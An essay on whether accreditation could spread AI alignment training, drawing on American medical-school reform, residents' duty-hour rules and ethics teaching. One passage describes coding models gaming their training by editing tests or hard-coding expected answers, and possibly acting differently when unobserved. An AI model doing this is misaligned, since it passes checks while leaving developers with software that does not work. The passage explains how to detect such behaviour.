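# Accreditation as a way to put safety and alignment training into machine learning education

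## What accreditation is and how it changes what is taught

Accreditation is periodic outside review that approves a school, degree or training programme if it meets published standards. An accreditor writes those standards and carries out the reviews. In the United States most accreditors are private non-profit associations, and volunteers from the relevant profession do much of the work. Medical and engineering accreditors have at times changed what students learn, including what they learn about safety and ethics. Accreditation might therefore also help more of the people who build AI systems learn the newer skill of keeping those systems to their intended purpose. How likely that is depends on who writes the standards, who checks that schools meet them, and what a school loses by ignoring them.

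ABET, a federation of professional societies, accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States and abroad. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits American MD programmes. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies, the hospital programmes in which new doctors train for several years after the MD. In the United Kingdom, the British Computer Society accredits computing degrees, which then count towards professional titles such as Chartered Engineer.

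### How a review works

People who practise or teach a subject write most of its accreditation standards. Of the LCME's 21 voting members, 17 are medical educators or practising physicians, two are medical students and two are members of the public. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026), each commission drafts the general criteria that bind every programme under it. Professional societies normally draft the program criteria, which add requirements for one named discipline, such as cybersecurity. ABET then publishes any substantive change for at least 180 days of public comment. A campaigner would therefore take a proposal to the computing commission's criteria committee if they wanted every computing student to study alignment, or to a professional society if they wanted it only in AI degrees.

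A school initiates the review by applying to ABET by 31 January. By 1 July it submits a self-study, a report on how the programme meets each criterion. A team made up of a chair and one evaluator for each programme under review visits between September and December, normally for three days. The visitors interview students and staff, read graded student work and inspect the facilities, then tell the institution's leaders what they found. The school later receives a written draft of the findings and has 30 days to respond. The commission decides the following July.

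A programme that falls short rarely loses accreditation at once. A programme with a clean review has its next full review in six years. One with what ABET calls a weakness must submit a report or receive another visit, typically after two years. An accredited programme with a deficiency, meaning that it fails a criterion outright, also typically gets about two years to fix it, and ABET usually withdraws accreditation only after that.

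Medical schools go through a similar sequence about every eight years, under the LCME's *Guidelines for the Planning and Conduct of Accreditation Survey Visits* (2024). The visiting team has four to six members, and students contribute an independent analysis alongside the school's own data. One of the visitors is often a "faculty fellow" from a school whose own visit is two or three years off, which helps pass on what reviewers look for. Preparing for a visit takes considerable work. Boston University's *About the LCME Accreditation Process* describes subcommittees that work through the school's data and each write a report for a central task force, which then writes the self-study. If accreditation affects teaching, much of the effect probably comes during this preparation, when a committee finds that nobody teaches a topic on the list and has to assign it to someone.

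### Approving a university and approving a degree

Some accreditors approve a whole university, and others approve one programme at a time. ABET accredits programmes, not institutions or departments, but it requires an American university to have institutional accreditation before it will review the university's degrees. An institutional accreditor reviews finances, governance and teaching across the university, and has little reason to care what a machine learning course contains. A programme accreditor can review the individual topics taught.

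How detailed ABET's requirements are depends partly on a degree's name, because a programme must satisfy every set of program criteria that its title implies. ABET has proposed criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Once adopted, they would apply to a degree named "Artificial Intelligence" but not to a computer science degree, even if its students took the same machine learning courses.

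### Rules about inputs and rules about outcomes

An input rule sets what a programme must have, such as hours, topics, staff and laboratories. The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2027), which takes effect in July 2028, requires at least 130 weeks of instruction. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) require at least 30 semester credit hours of computing topics, which must include security, privacy and the effects of computing on society.

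A student outcome is a statement of what graduates must be able to do, and the programme has to assess whether they can. ABET has five for all bachelor's degrees in computing. One is that graduates can make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". Accreditors commonly mix the two kinds of rule. The LCME, for example, counts weeks of instruction and also makes each school's faculty define its objectives in terms of outcomes.

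Inputs such as required hours are easy to check, but a student can complete every hour and learn nothing. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but the check is less strict because the programme chooses how to assess them. ABET's visitors review the department's evidence and samples of graded work, and do not examine the students. A department could assess the ethics outcome with a demanding practical exercise or a single leniently marked essay, and a visiting team might well accept either.

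The LCME's coming standards for medical schools require teaching on the appropriate use of AI in diagnosis and patient management. This is an input rule, because it specifies a topic but lets the faculty decide how deeply to cover it. It also concerns doctors who use AI tools rather than engineers who train AI models.

### Where an accreditor's power comes from

The LCME calls its accreditation voluntary, but says that eligibility for the national licensing examination, ACGME-accredited residencies, some federal grants and, in most states, a medical licence depends on it. FAIMER's *DORA*, a directory of bodies that accredit medical schools, likewise lists LCME accreditation as both voluntary and required for licensure. No law forces a medical school to apply, but a school whose graduates could not become doctors would soon have no students. The pressure to apply comes from licensing, a legal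 rule that only people with a state-approved credential may do certain work.

Engineering has a weaker version of this. Many licensing bodies require a degree from an ABET-accredited programme, though plenty of engineers never need a licence.

Public money also gives accreditors power. Students at an American college can use federal grants and loans only if a recognised accreditor has approved the college. Beltramini (2026), writing for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a campaign group critical of accreditors, puts the sum at over $100 billion a year. This power belongs mainly to the accreditors of whole institutions, so it gives ABET little influence over a computing department. Programme accreditation matters more to the funding of residencies, because Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, helps pay hospitals for training doctors in approved programmes.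 A residency that lost its accreditation could lose this funding as well.

The government also sets terms for the accreditors it recognises, including the LCME. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* proposed changing those terms to carry out a presidential order on accreditation. The department issued the final rule in October, and it takes effect in July 2027. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that new accreditors will no longer need two years of activity before they seek recognition. This could make it easier to found an accreditor with demanding rules on AI safety, or for a school to find a laxer accreditor than its current one. The rule also bars accreditors from enforcing what the administration defines as illegal diversity requirements, so the government can block accreditation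 requirements as well as support them.

Where neither law nor money gives a programme a reason to seek accreditation, it may still do so for its reputation and its standing with employers. ABET publishes a list of accredited programmes and lets them use its logo, but it treats its criteria as minimum standards and rejects their use for ranking programmes. Accreditation probably helps a little-known department more than a famous one, whose graduates will find jobs anyway.

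A standard without such backing is fully voluntary, since a school can ignore it and lose nothing. Accreditation in computing is nearly this voluntary, because nobody needs an accredited degree, or any degree, to train a machine learning model. That will stay true unless one of the proposals to license AI engineers becomes law.

### What alignment competence means

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. AI safety is the broader work of preventing harm from AI systems. For example, stopping thieves from copying a model is safety work even if the model does exactly what its developer intended.

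A company might train a model to repair software by rewarding it whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. The model may learn to edit the tests, or to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Developers have caught real coding models doing both. Either method raises the model's score without fixing the software. Such a model is misaligned because its developers wanted working software but trained it to pass tests.

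Alignment competence is the ability to recognise, test for and reduce misaligned behaviour in a system one is building. Before trusting that score, an engineer with this competence would have checked whether the model could write to the test files and whether it did as well on a second set of tests not used in training. They would also have read a few dozen of its top-scoring repairs and checked whether it behaved differently when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the work. Any fix for cheating would also need testing, because penalising the cheating that is detected may leave a model that still cheats undetected.

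Any machine learning practitioner, meaning anyone who trains, adapts, evaluates or deploys models as part of their work, could learn to do all of this without becoming a researcher. But a course about raising a model's accuracy could leave all of it out.

### From a standard to less harm

For accreditation to prevent harm, five things have to happen in turn:

1. An accreditor adopts a standard that asks for the right thing.
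2. Programmes change their curriculum, and do more than relabel an old lecture.
3. Students learn the material well enough to use it unaided.
4. Graduates act on it at work, with a deadline close and a manager who wants the model shipped.
5. Less harm follows.

Evidence becomes scarcer at each step from the accreditation standard to its effect on serious harm. Anyone can read the standard. Many syllabuses are also public, but ABET keeps its correspondence with schools confidential, so outsiders cannot learn why a programme passed. Measuring what students learned requires testing them, but researchers often just ask graduates how able they feel. Those graduates go on to work for thousands of employers, few of which record whether a particular engineer ran a particular check, and many of which prefer to keep their failures private. Serious harm is rare, may occur years later, and has many causes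 besides an engineer's education.

The effect of a requirement is also diluted at each step between the curriculum and the workplace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new requirement leads 80% of programmes to teach a skill properly, that half of their students master it, and that 30% of those then use it at work when they otherwise would not have. The requirement has changed the conduct of 12% of graduates (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). The number of people a study needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting this change would take about 70 times as many people as detecting a change in every graduate. A study that finds no drop in harm may have been too small to detect one.

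Comparing the years before and after a standard doesn't by itself show what the standard changed. Suppose doctors who graduate in 2032 use AI tools with better judgement than those who graduated in 2026. The LCME's new requirement might be the reason, but so might better tools, hospitals' own rules, or six more years of familiarity with AI. Accreditors also tend to write down what good schools already do, so a standard can appear to cause a trend that it followed. And when an accreditor acts after a disaster, accident counts have often been unusually high and will tend to fall back whatever anyone teaches.

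A successful course can also raise the number of recorded mistakes, because people who have learned to notice mistakes report more of them.

A comparison group helps with some of this. Review cycles supply an imperfect one, since some programmes are reviewed under a new rule in its first year and others not until five or six years later. The later programmes have also read the rule, and if they change their teaching early to prepare, the two groups will look alike even if the standard changed both.

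## The closing of weak American medical schools, 1905 to 1915

The number of medical schools in the United States fell by about 41%, from 162 in 1904 to 95 in 1915. Some of the lost schools merged with stronger neighbours, and most of the others closed. This is the best-known case of outside review changing how a profession trains its members, and one of the few in which economists have tried to measure whether fewer people died as a result.

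Many of the schools were businesses owned by groups of doctors, who lectured in them and shared the fees. This gave the owners a strong incentive to admit anyone who could pay. States granted charters freely and did little to check the schools afterwards. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) reports that in 1900 only 22 states required new doctors to have a diploma and pass an examination, and that six accepted any diploma.

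### How a rating became binding

The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body, founded a Council on Medical Education in 1904. A year later, the AMA recommended that medical students finish high school before starting and then train for five years, including one year of basic science. The council inspected 160 schools in 1906 and found that 82 met its standards, according to the blog Healthcare Economist (2006). The AMA then began rating schools as class A (acceptable), class B (could be saved) or class C (needed complete reorganisation).

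A class C rating had no legal effect on its own, because the AMA could neither close a school nor stop its graduates from practising. State licensing boards could stop the graduates, and Moehling and colleagues report that 31 states were refusing to license any graduate of a class C school by 1914.

Class C schools then ran out of money. Students could see that a class C degree was useless in most of the country, and went elsewhere. The schools lost fees, which were often nearly all their income. To earn a better rating, a school needed laboratories, full-time teachers and a hospital, and had to turn away applicants with too little schooling, which cut its fees again. In 1913 Johns Hopkins, the model for the reformers, spent $110,000 on full-time departments of medicine, surgery and paediatrics and recovered $10,000 of it from patients. A few years earlier, nearly half of American medical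 schools each had a total income below $10,000.

That last figure comes from the Carnegie Foundation's survey of medical schools, which the AMA's council had suggested in 1908. The foundation gave the job to Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree. In *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, Flexner (1910) described each school, often savagely. At a homeopathic school in Louisville, the equipment in one room was a dirty, tattered manikin, and in another it was a single guinea pig. Flexner wanted to cut the number of schools from 155 to 31.

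Flexner expected the state boards to eliminate weak schools, ideally through a practical examination that no badly trained doctor could pass. But the existing examinations were mostly written, and publishers sold books of past questions with answers. In 1906 the worst school in Chicago, which had no entrance requirement, no laboratory teaching and no hospital, had the best record of any Chicago school in the state board examinations. Flexner argued that until the examinations improved, boards should refuse to examine applicants from plainly unfit schools. *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards* (1911) records that the boards' national association adopted this recommendation in February 1911.

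Historians disagree about how much Flexner's report contributed to the closings. The ratings came first, and the better schools had been raising their standards since the 1870s. But the report made front pages, and Moehling and colleagues think it probably prompted some legislatures to act.

Publicity seems to have had little effect without legal enforcement. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, used annual directories to track doctors in New York State, outside New York City, from 1903 to 1914. Doctors from schools that Flexner had condemned were about three times as likely to move away or retire after the report if they had arrived in the area within the previous two years. Andrews found no effect on those who had been there longer. Patients who already knew their doctor apparently didn't care what the newspapers said about his or her old school. A licensing board could apply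 the same judgement to every new graduate, whether or not patients cared.

Private funding added to the pressure on weak schools. By 1936 the Rockefeller-funded General Education Board had given $91 million to selected medical schools, with two-thirds going to seven of them. These figures come from the sociologist Paul Starr, as quoted by Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet hostile to the reform. The number of new doctors each year fell from 5,700 in 1906 to 2,700 in 1921.

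### Fewer doctors and fewer deaths

Medical school closures could have worsened a county's health by reducing its supply of new doctors, or improved it if those doctors were doing harm. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, used the uneven geography of the closures to test this. For every American county between 1900 and 1930, they estimated how much of its likely supply of new doctors the closures had removed, based on the county's distance from each closed school, how many doctors the school used to produce, and when it closed.

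Suppose a county is within 300 miles of two schools, one producing 2% of the country's new doctors and the other 1% (these figures are invented). The first closes in 1909 and the second in 1912. The county's score is zero until 1909, 2% from 1909, and 3% from 1912. A county far from any closure stays at zero.

In *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment*, an earlier version of the work, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain some of these choices. Distance matters because about 90% of graduates practised within 200 miles of their school. The researchers measured each school's size by its number of graduates from 1901 to 1904, before the main wave of closures, so that a school that shrank before closing still counts at its old size.

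The method is difference-in-differences: it tests whether deaths fell further in counties with high scores than in counties with low ones over the same years. The 2023 version fits an equation of the form

expected outcome = exp(county effect + year effect + β × closure score + county characteristics)

where β is the effect of interest. The county effect removes anything permanent about a place, such as its climate. The year effect removes anything that changed across the whole country at once.

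In the 2025 estimates, nearby closures reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%, even after other doctors moved in and older ones put off retirement. Infant mortality fell by 8%, and mortality among everyone else by 4%.

These figures are reliable only if high-score and low-score counties would otherwise have followed the same trends. Most of the closed schools were in large cities, and cities were cleaning up their water and sewage in the same years. As a partial check, the 2023 version leaves out every county within 50 miles of a closure, and the estimated loss of doctors hardly changes, so the loss was not limited to the cities where schools closed. Sanitation could still have improved faster in the regions around those cities, which is a greater concern for the estimates of deaths.

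It is also hard to tell which change saved the lives. In the 2023 estimates, the number of professional nurses grew more slowly where closures were heavy, the number of practical nurses (who had less training) grew faster, and closures did not affect the number of midwives. The mortality figures combine all these changes, so some infants may have lived because a practical nurse came instead of a doctor, or because an experienced doctor kept working for another five years. Clay and colleagues suggest that the main reason was a smaller supply of badly trained doctors. That seems the most likely explanation, since deaths would probably not have fallen if the missing doctors had been doing much good.

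The result is very little evidence about curricula, because the closure score does not measure what any school taught. If every surviving school had started to teach bacteriology properly in 1912, and their graduates had spread evenly across the country, the year effect would have absorbed the whole benefit. Better teaching may also have saved many lives, but this study could not have detected that.

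### Who could no longer become a doctor

Seven medical schools for Black students were open when Flexner toured the country. He recommended keeping two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, and the other five closed between 1910 and 1923. Few other medical schools would take Black applicants. From the 1940s to the 1960s, Howard and Meharry together trained about 90% of Black American doctors, according to *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020).

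Campbell and colleagues estimate that the five closed schools would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each school, which had averaged between three and eleven graduates a year, would have added about one more graduate every year until it reached 100 a year. If the schools had stayed at their old size, they would have produced about 3,000 doctors. Losing even that many would have been serious for patients whom many white doctors and hospitals turned away.

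Flexner usually gets the blame for the closing of Black medical schools. The Marshall Project's *The Black Mortality Gap and a Century Old Document* (2021) describes his report as imposing exacting standards without the means to meet them. *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012), a study of enrolments from 1901 to 1930, puts more weight on the AMA, the state boards and the shortage of premedical schooling open to Black students. It also presents evidence that Flexner treated Howard and Meharry more leniently than comparable white schools. If that is right, the closures resulted mostly from ratings and licensing, and would probably have happened without Flexner's report.

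Women's share of American doctors also fell, from 6% in 1900 to 4% in 1940, and did not return to its earlier level until after 1960. Moehling and colleagues identify the school closures as one of two causes. Women tended to study at small schools with little money. Of the schools where women had made up at least a fifth of the students in 1893–94, 78% had closed by 1920, compared with 58% of other schools.

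The other was the entry rules at schools that survived. These schools began requiring two years of college at different dates, so Moehling and colleagues could compare schools that had adopted the rule with those that hadn't yet. The rule cut women's share of enrolment by about 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 4.6%. The gap between the numbers of men and women earning college degrees stayed roughly constant outside the war years, so a lack of qualified women doesn't seem to explain the drop. At the University of Michigan in the mid-1920s, 85% of women entering medicine already had a bachelor's degree, against 44% of men. With fewer competitors and more applicants than places, a school could turn women away and still fill its classes. Northwestern admitted four women a year, enough for one all-female dissecting team.

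The effect on rural areas is more disputed. *Medical education reforms and the origins of the rural physician shortage*, by Thomasson and colleagues, reports that new graduates became 40% less likely to settle in rural areas over the first two decades of the twentieth century. Observers in the 1920s doubted that the reforms were to blame, since doctors trained under the old system were also leaving the countryside for higher incomes in the towns. Thomasson and colleagues agree that cities attracted all doctors, but find that graduates of schools with strict entry rules were more strongly attracted. They cannot tell whether the training changed what doctors wanted or the entry rules kept out rural students who would have gone home to practise.

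### Whose interests the reform served

Accreditation backed by licensing restricts entry to a profession, which most benefits its existing members. The AMA's members stood to earn more if fewer doctors qualified, and some reformers said so openly. At the 1911 meeting of licensing boards, F. C. Waite, a doctor from Cleveland, listed the evils of training too many doctors and put lower average incomes first. According to *Licensing American Physicians* (Sandvick, 2013), regular physicians had originally promoted licensing laws to marginalise their competitors. Flexner, who had no practice to protect, also thought there were far too many doctors, and praised Seattle's physicians for "unique wisdom" in not starting a medical school in a crowded market. The local medical society had even appointed a committee to condemn a proposed preparatory course at the state university.

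The mortality findings are the best evidence against the claim that the reform was only a way to raise fees. Although areas near the closed schools had fewer doctors, fewer patients died. Self-interest may well explain why the AMA pushed so hard, but the public still gained. Earlier work by the economists Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim similarly found that early state licensing laws raised doctors' incomes and also reduced deaths from some diseases that doctors could treat.

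This defence covers only part of the reform, though, because Clay and colleagues measured the effect of closing schools. Their result doesn't show that patients needed every surviving school to demand two years of college, or that the two Black schools had to be left to train nearly all the country's Black doctors. A state could have refused to license graduates of the worst schools and also paid for better ones to replace them, but the profession had little reason to ask for that funding.

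### Removing schools and adding subjects

AMA figures in Time's *Medicine* show that total enrolment fell from 28,142 in 1904 to 12,930 in 1919, while the share of students in better-equipped colleges rose from 4% to 88%. The number of students in such colleges therefore rose about tenfold, from roughly 1,100 to 11,400. Closing weak schools could not have caused this increase by itself, so many schools must have improved or expanded. But they did so by replacing most of what a medical school consisted of, including its students, teachers and laboratories.

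Some state boards had tried to rescue poor schools by prescribing the course in detail, down to the hours in each subject. Flexner was scornful of this. Teachers and students could sign the attendance register as required, he wrote, but "the instruction will probably be no whit improved by such police regulation". The reforms of 1905 to 1915 worked mainly by removing schools that could not teach medicine. That depended on a power over licences that no accreditor has over people who train AI models. The evidence that removing these schools saved lives is fairly good, but it gives much less reason to expect that adding one required subject to an otherwise sound degree would do the same.

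## Working hours, ethics and patient safety in doctors' training

Since the 1980s, American medical accreditors have mostly added requirements to sound programmes instead of closing bad ones. They have limited how long residents may work, made schools teach ethics, and told hospitals to make sure doctors hand over patients properly when a shift ends. The limits on hours changed how hospitals ran but had no clear effect on patient deaths. Ethics teaching spread to nearly every medical school, but there is little sign that it changed how doctors behave. The best results came from a short handover routine that residents practised and then used every day, although researchers, not an accreditor, introduced it.

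### Limits on residents' hours

American medical residents once commonly worked 100 hours a week. In 1984 Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital under the care of residents working very long shifts. New York State later limited residents to 80 hours a week, and the ACGME applied the same limit nationally in July 2003. According to Penn Medicine, the national rules also gave residents one day off in seven and at least ten hours off between shifts. A shift could last 24 hours, plus six more for teaching and handing over patients.

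Tired doctors make mistakes, so shorter hours should help patients. But shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and the doctor taking over may not know what the previous one was worried about. Nobody knew in 2003 which effect would be larger.

Volpp, Rosen and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality among patients in VA hospitals in the first 2 years*, studied 318,636 patients at 131 hospitals for military veterans between 2000 and 2005. They compared hospitals with many residents per bed to those with few, because the rule on residents' working hours should matter most where residents do most of the work. They found no difference in the first year after the rule. By the second year, among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, strokes or gastrointestinal bleeding, deaths within 30 days of admission had fallen further in the hospitals with many residents. The extra fall was 0.7 percentage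 points, or about 11%, in a hospital at the 75th percentile for residents per bed compared with one at the 25th. They found no difference for surgical patients.

A companion study of more than eight million Medicare admissions found no significant change in mortality for medical or surgical patients, according to PSNet's *Mortality among hospitalized Medicare beneficiaries in the first 2 years* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. Volpp told Penn Medicine that veterans' hospitals depend more on residents, probably overwork them less, and have better information systems to make up for the extra handovers. That could explain the difference. But the Medicare study was about 25 times larger, and an improvement in one year for some patients in one hospital system is weak evidence that the rule saved lives.

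Longer follow-up complicated the findings. In *Teaching Hospital Five-Year Mortality Trends in the Wake of Duty Hour Reforms*, Volpp, Small and colleagues (2013) followed 13.7 million Medicare patients up to 2008. They found no consistent change in mortality in the first three years after the reform. In the fourth and fifth years, the odds of death for medical patients were 12% to 13% lower in hospitals with more residents, relative to the others. The researchers said it was unclear whether the reform was responsible. It would be odd for a rule that applied from the first day to show an effect only in the fourth year, and teaching hospitals may have improved for other reasons.

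In 2011 the ACGME went further and limited interns (first-year residents) to 16 hours at a stretch. *Association of the 2011 ACGME resident duty hour reforms with mortality* (Patel, Volpp and colleagues, 2014) examined 6.4 million Medicare admissions and found no significant change in deaths or readmissions in the year after the reforms.

### Two randomised trials

The ACGME then helped fund two national trials in which randomly chosen programmes could ignore some of its rules. This random assignment provides much better evidence than a comparison of the years before and after a reform. Few accreditation requirements have been tested this way.

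The first trial, FIRST, covered 117 general surgery programmes in 2014–15. Half followed the standard rules. The other half could ignore the limits on shift length and the required time off between shifts, but still had to keep to 80 hours a week. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. Among surgical residents, 7% of those under the flexible rules reported leaving in the middle of an operation, compared with 13% of those under the standard rules. Residents under the flexible rules were also less likely to report handing over patients with unresolved problems.

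The second trial, iCOMPARE, tested similar flexibility in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. Compared with the previous year, 30-day mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The fall was about 0.4 percentage points smaller under flexible rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new arrangement is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The iCOMPARE researchers set their margin at one percentage point, and the upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points. Flexible hours narrowly passed, but the trial could not rule out up to nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Anyone who thinks that is a lot has reason to be cautious about saying the trial showed long shifts to be safe.

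The results for training were mixed too. Medicine Matters' *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (2018) is a summary from the Johns Hopkins department whose training director led this part of iCOMPARE. It reports that interns in both groups spent similar shares of their time on patient care and education, and had similar exam scores (68.9% under flexible rules and 69.4% under standard ones). But in a survey that about half the interns answered, those under flexible rules had about two and a half times the odds of being dissatisfied with their well-being. Their programme directors were more satisfied than directors under standard rules, particularly with the time for bedside teaching.

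In March 2017, before these results were available, the ACGME's chief executive announced that interns could again work for 24 hours, plus up to four more to hand over their patients (Nasca, 2017). The 80-hour weekly limit stayed, and work done at home now counted towards it. He relied on FIRST and noted that iCOMPARE was still under way. He argued mainly that the 16-hour limit had disrupted teams and supervision without making patients safer, and that new doctors should learn to handle long nights while someone more experienced is there to help.

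FIRST gave reasonable support for that decision in surgery, where a resident may need to stay to the end of an operation. The support was weaker for internal medicine, where interns preferred the stricter rules. If shift length makes little difference to patients, their safety is not a strong reason to impose or remove the 16-hour limit. The choice then depends on how an accreditor weighs continuity of care against interns' quality of life.

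### What later reviews found

The ACGME is revising its rules again, over about three years. In October 2025, Lark, Airhart and colleagues reviewed 24 studies for the ACGME in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements* and found no significant differences in deaths, readmissions, length of stay or exam scores. The ACGME commissioned the review, the journal did not put it through its usual peer review, and one of its authors, Karl Bilimoria, had led the FIRST trial. The review lists the iCOMPARE trial among the grounds for the 2017 change, which can't be right because the trial's first results appeared a year later.

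Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies from several countries. When they pooled the 25 with usable figures on patient deaths, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death, in surgery and elsewhere. But the benefit outside surgery disappeared when they left out studies that covered more than five years, probably because the longer studies also captured the effects of other improvements in care. The randomised trials showed no benefit. Daitch and colleagues judged that 95% of the observational studies had a high risk of bias.

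Shorter shifts may even do harm if hospitals don't hire more staff. The ROSTERS trial, in the children's intensive care units of six hospitals, found that residents on shifts of 16 hours or less made serious errors more often than residents on shifts of 24 hours or more. Lark and colleagues explain that the results varied between hospitals and were worse where residents had heavier workloads. Residents on the shorter schedule probably had to do the same work in less time, with more handovers.

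The clearest benefits went to the residents. One study in Daitch and colleagues' review found that first-year residents reported 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments after the 2011 rules. The exact sizes are doubtful because the residents reported these themselves, but it's hard to believe that exhausted people drive as safely as rested ones. There is also little sign that working less made them worse doctors. Another study in the review, Jena, Schoemaker and Bhattacharya (2014), found that doctors who had trained under the shorter hours had no worse patient outcomes after residency.

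Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of residents' mistakes, so the hours limits may have prevented some errors without changing the number of deaths. Still, this was a favourable case for an accreditation rule. The ACGME could define a breach precisely and had real power over hospitals, and the rule governed conduct directly, without anyone having to learn a skill and remember it years later. Since studies of millions of patients found no clear benefit, studies of a required course are even less likely to find one.

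### Required ethics teaching

The LCME has required medical schools to teach ethics since 1985. In the same year a group of ethicists published the DeCamp Report, which set out a basic ethics curriculum and argued that every American medical school should require it. In 1999 the ACGME made professionalism one of six competencies that residencies would have to teach and assess.

*Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* reports that in 1985, 84% of the schools that answered a survey already taught "human values" in the first two years. The standard therefore partly described what schools were already doing. It also reports that by 1989, 43 of 127 schools had a required ethics course, and 100 covered ethics within other courses. A literature search in 2005 found that nearly all schools taught the subject but still did not agree on what to teach or how to judge the quality of the teaching.

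The current wording of the standard, which *7.7 Medical Ethics* reproduces, leaves most of this to each school. Schools must teach students medical ethics both before and while they care for patients, and must require them to behave ethically. For its review, a school explains where it teaches and assesses ethics and how it deals with breaches, and supplies the forms or tests it uses.

*The essential role of medical ethics education in achieving professionalism*, a 2015 guide for teachers known as the Romanell Report, says that the quality, extent and focus of ethics teaching vary, particularly after medical school. This variation is a problem because residents make far more decisions about real patients than students do.

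Much less is known about whether this teaching improves conduct. *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students* argues that schools do not improve even students' moral reasoning, which is much easier to improve than behaviour under pressure.

After forty years, there is still no good estimate of what the ethics requirement achieved. It applied to every school at once, and most schools already taught some ethics, so there was no comparison group of otherwise similar doctors without ethics training. The LCME could have created one by introducing the requirement at randomly chosen schools first, much as the ACGME later did with rules on working hours.

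Accreditors can also remove required topics. HealthDay's *Medical Schools No Longer Required to Teach Health Inequities* (2026) reports that the LCME has removed teaching about unequal health care from its standards for 2027–28, amid growing political pressure over diversity programmes. A topic that depends on an accreditor's requirement may be dropped if the accreditor is no longer willing to defend it.

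### Student misconduct and later discipline

Supporters of professionalism teaching often cite a 2005 study by Maxine Papadakis and colleagues. The researchers took 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state medical boards had later disciplined, and matched them with 469 graduates of the same schools and similar years who had clean records. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having unprofessional behaviour recorded in their medical school files. *Socialization to professionalism in medical schools* says that the behaviour most strongly linked to later discipline often included irresponsibility, poor initiative and a severely reduced capacity to improve.

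This is good evidence that some future offenders are recognisable early, but not that teaching changes them. Papadakis and colleagues matched doctors by school and year, so both groups had taken much the same courses, and the study could not compare good ethics teaching with bad, or with none. The students who behaved badly may have arrived at medical school with the same traits that got them into trouble twenty years later.

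Prediction can still be useful. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* suggests that boards ask licence applicants to report any disciplinary action from medical school, so that boards can watch those doctors more closely. But about a fifth of the doctors with clean records also had unprofessional behaviour in their student files. Refusing a licence to every student with such a file would exclude many people who would have been good doctors.

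### The hidden curriculum

Many critics of ethics courses think students learn how to behave mainly by copying the doctors above them. Medical educators call this the hidden curriculum. A student might learn in a lecture that patients must understand an operation before they agree to it, then watch a surgeon get a signature in thirty seconds from someone who is plainly confused. The student has a good reason to copy the surgeon, because the surgeon writes the student's evaluation.

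Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis surveyed students at six Pennsylvania medical schools in the early 1990s, several years after the LCME's ethics standard. About 60% of those who replied had seen other members of their medical team do something they considered unethical, and nearly as many had done so themselves. Only about a third of the students replied, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. *Exploring medical professionalism in undergraduate medical students* reported in 2025 that professionalism deteriorated over the years of training. That study surveyed different students in different years, so it could not track changes in individual students, but the result is what the critics would expect.

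Students may not think much of the formal teaching either. *Socialization to professionalism in medical schools* reports that students have said these sessions make them "cringe". It recommends that schools improve their teaching methods and also have senior doctors set a good example.

Two studies of practising doctors support the idea that where people train affects how they work later. King and colleagues (2013) studied medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies, such as meals and pens. They compared students who graduated before and after each policy, then compared that difference with the change at schools without a policy. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that their data covered 8,602 physicians and three newly marketed psychiatric drugs.

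King and colleagues found that doctors from schools with a gift policy had 56% lower odds of choosing lisdexamfetamine, a new stimulant, over older alternatives, and 75% lower odds of choosing paliperidone, a new antipsychotic. They found no significant difference for the third drug, an antidepressant. The estimates are imprecise, and prescribing fewer new drugs does not always help patients. Even so, the study found a difference in what doctors did years after they left school, and no one has shown that for an ethics lecture. A gift policy changes what students see every week and removes some of the temptation.

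But the people a policy covers have to know what it says. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's policy on conflicts of interest.

Asch and colleagues (2009) found a larger and more worrying difference in obstetrics. They studied 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programmes who had delivered babies in Florida and New York, and ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had major complications. The rate was 13.6% among women whose doctors had trained in the worst fifth of programmes and 10.3% among those whose doctors had trained in the best fifth. Better programmes may attract better doctors, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking hardly changed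 when the researchers adjusted for licensing examination scores, but those scores are a poor measure of how well someone operates.

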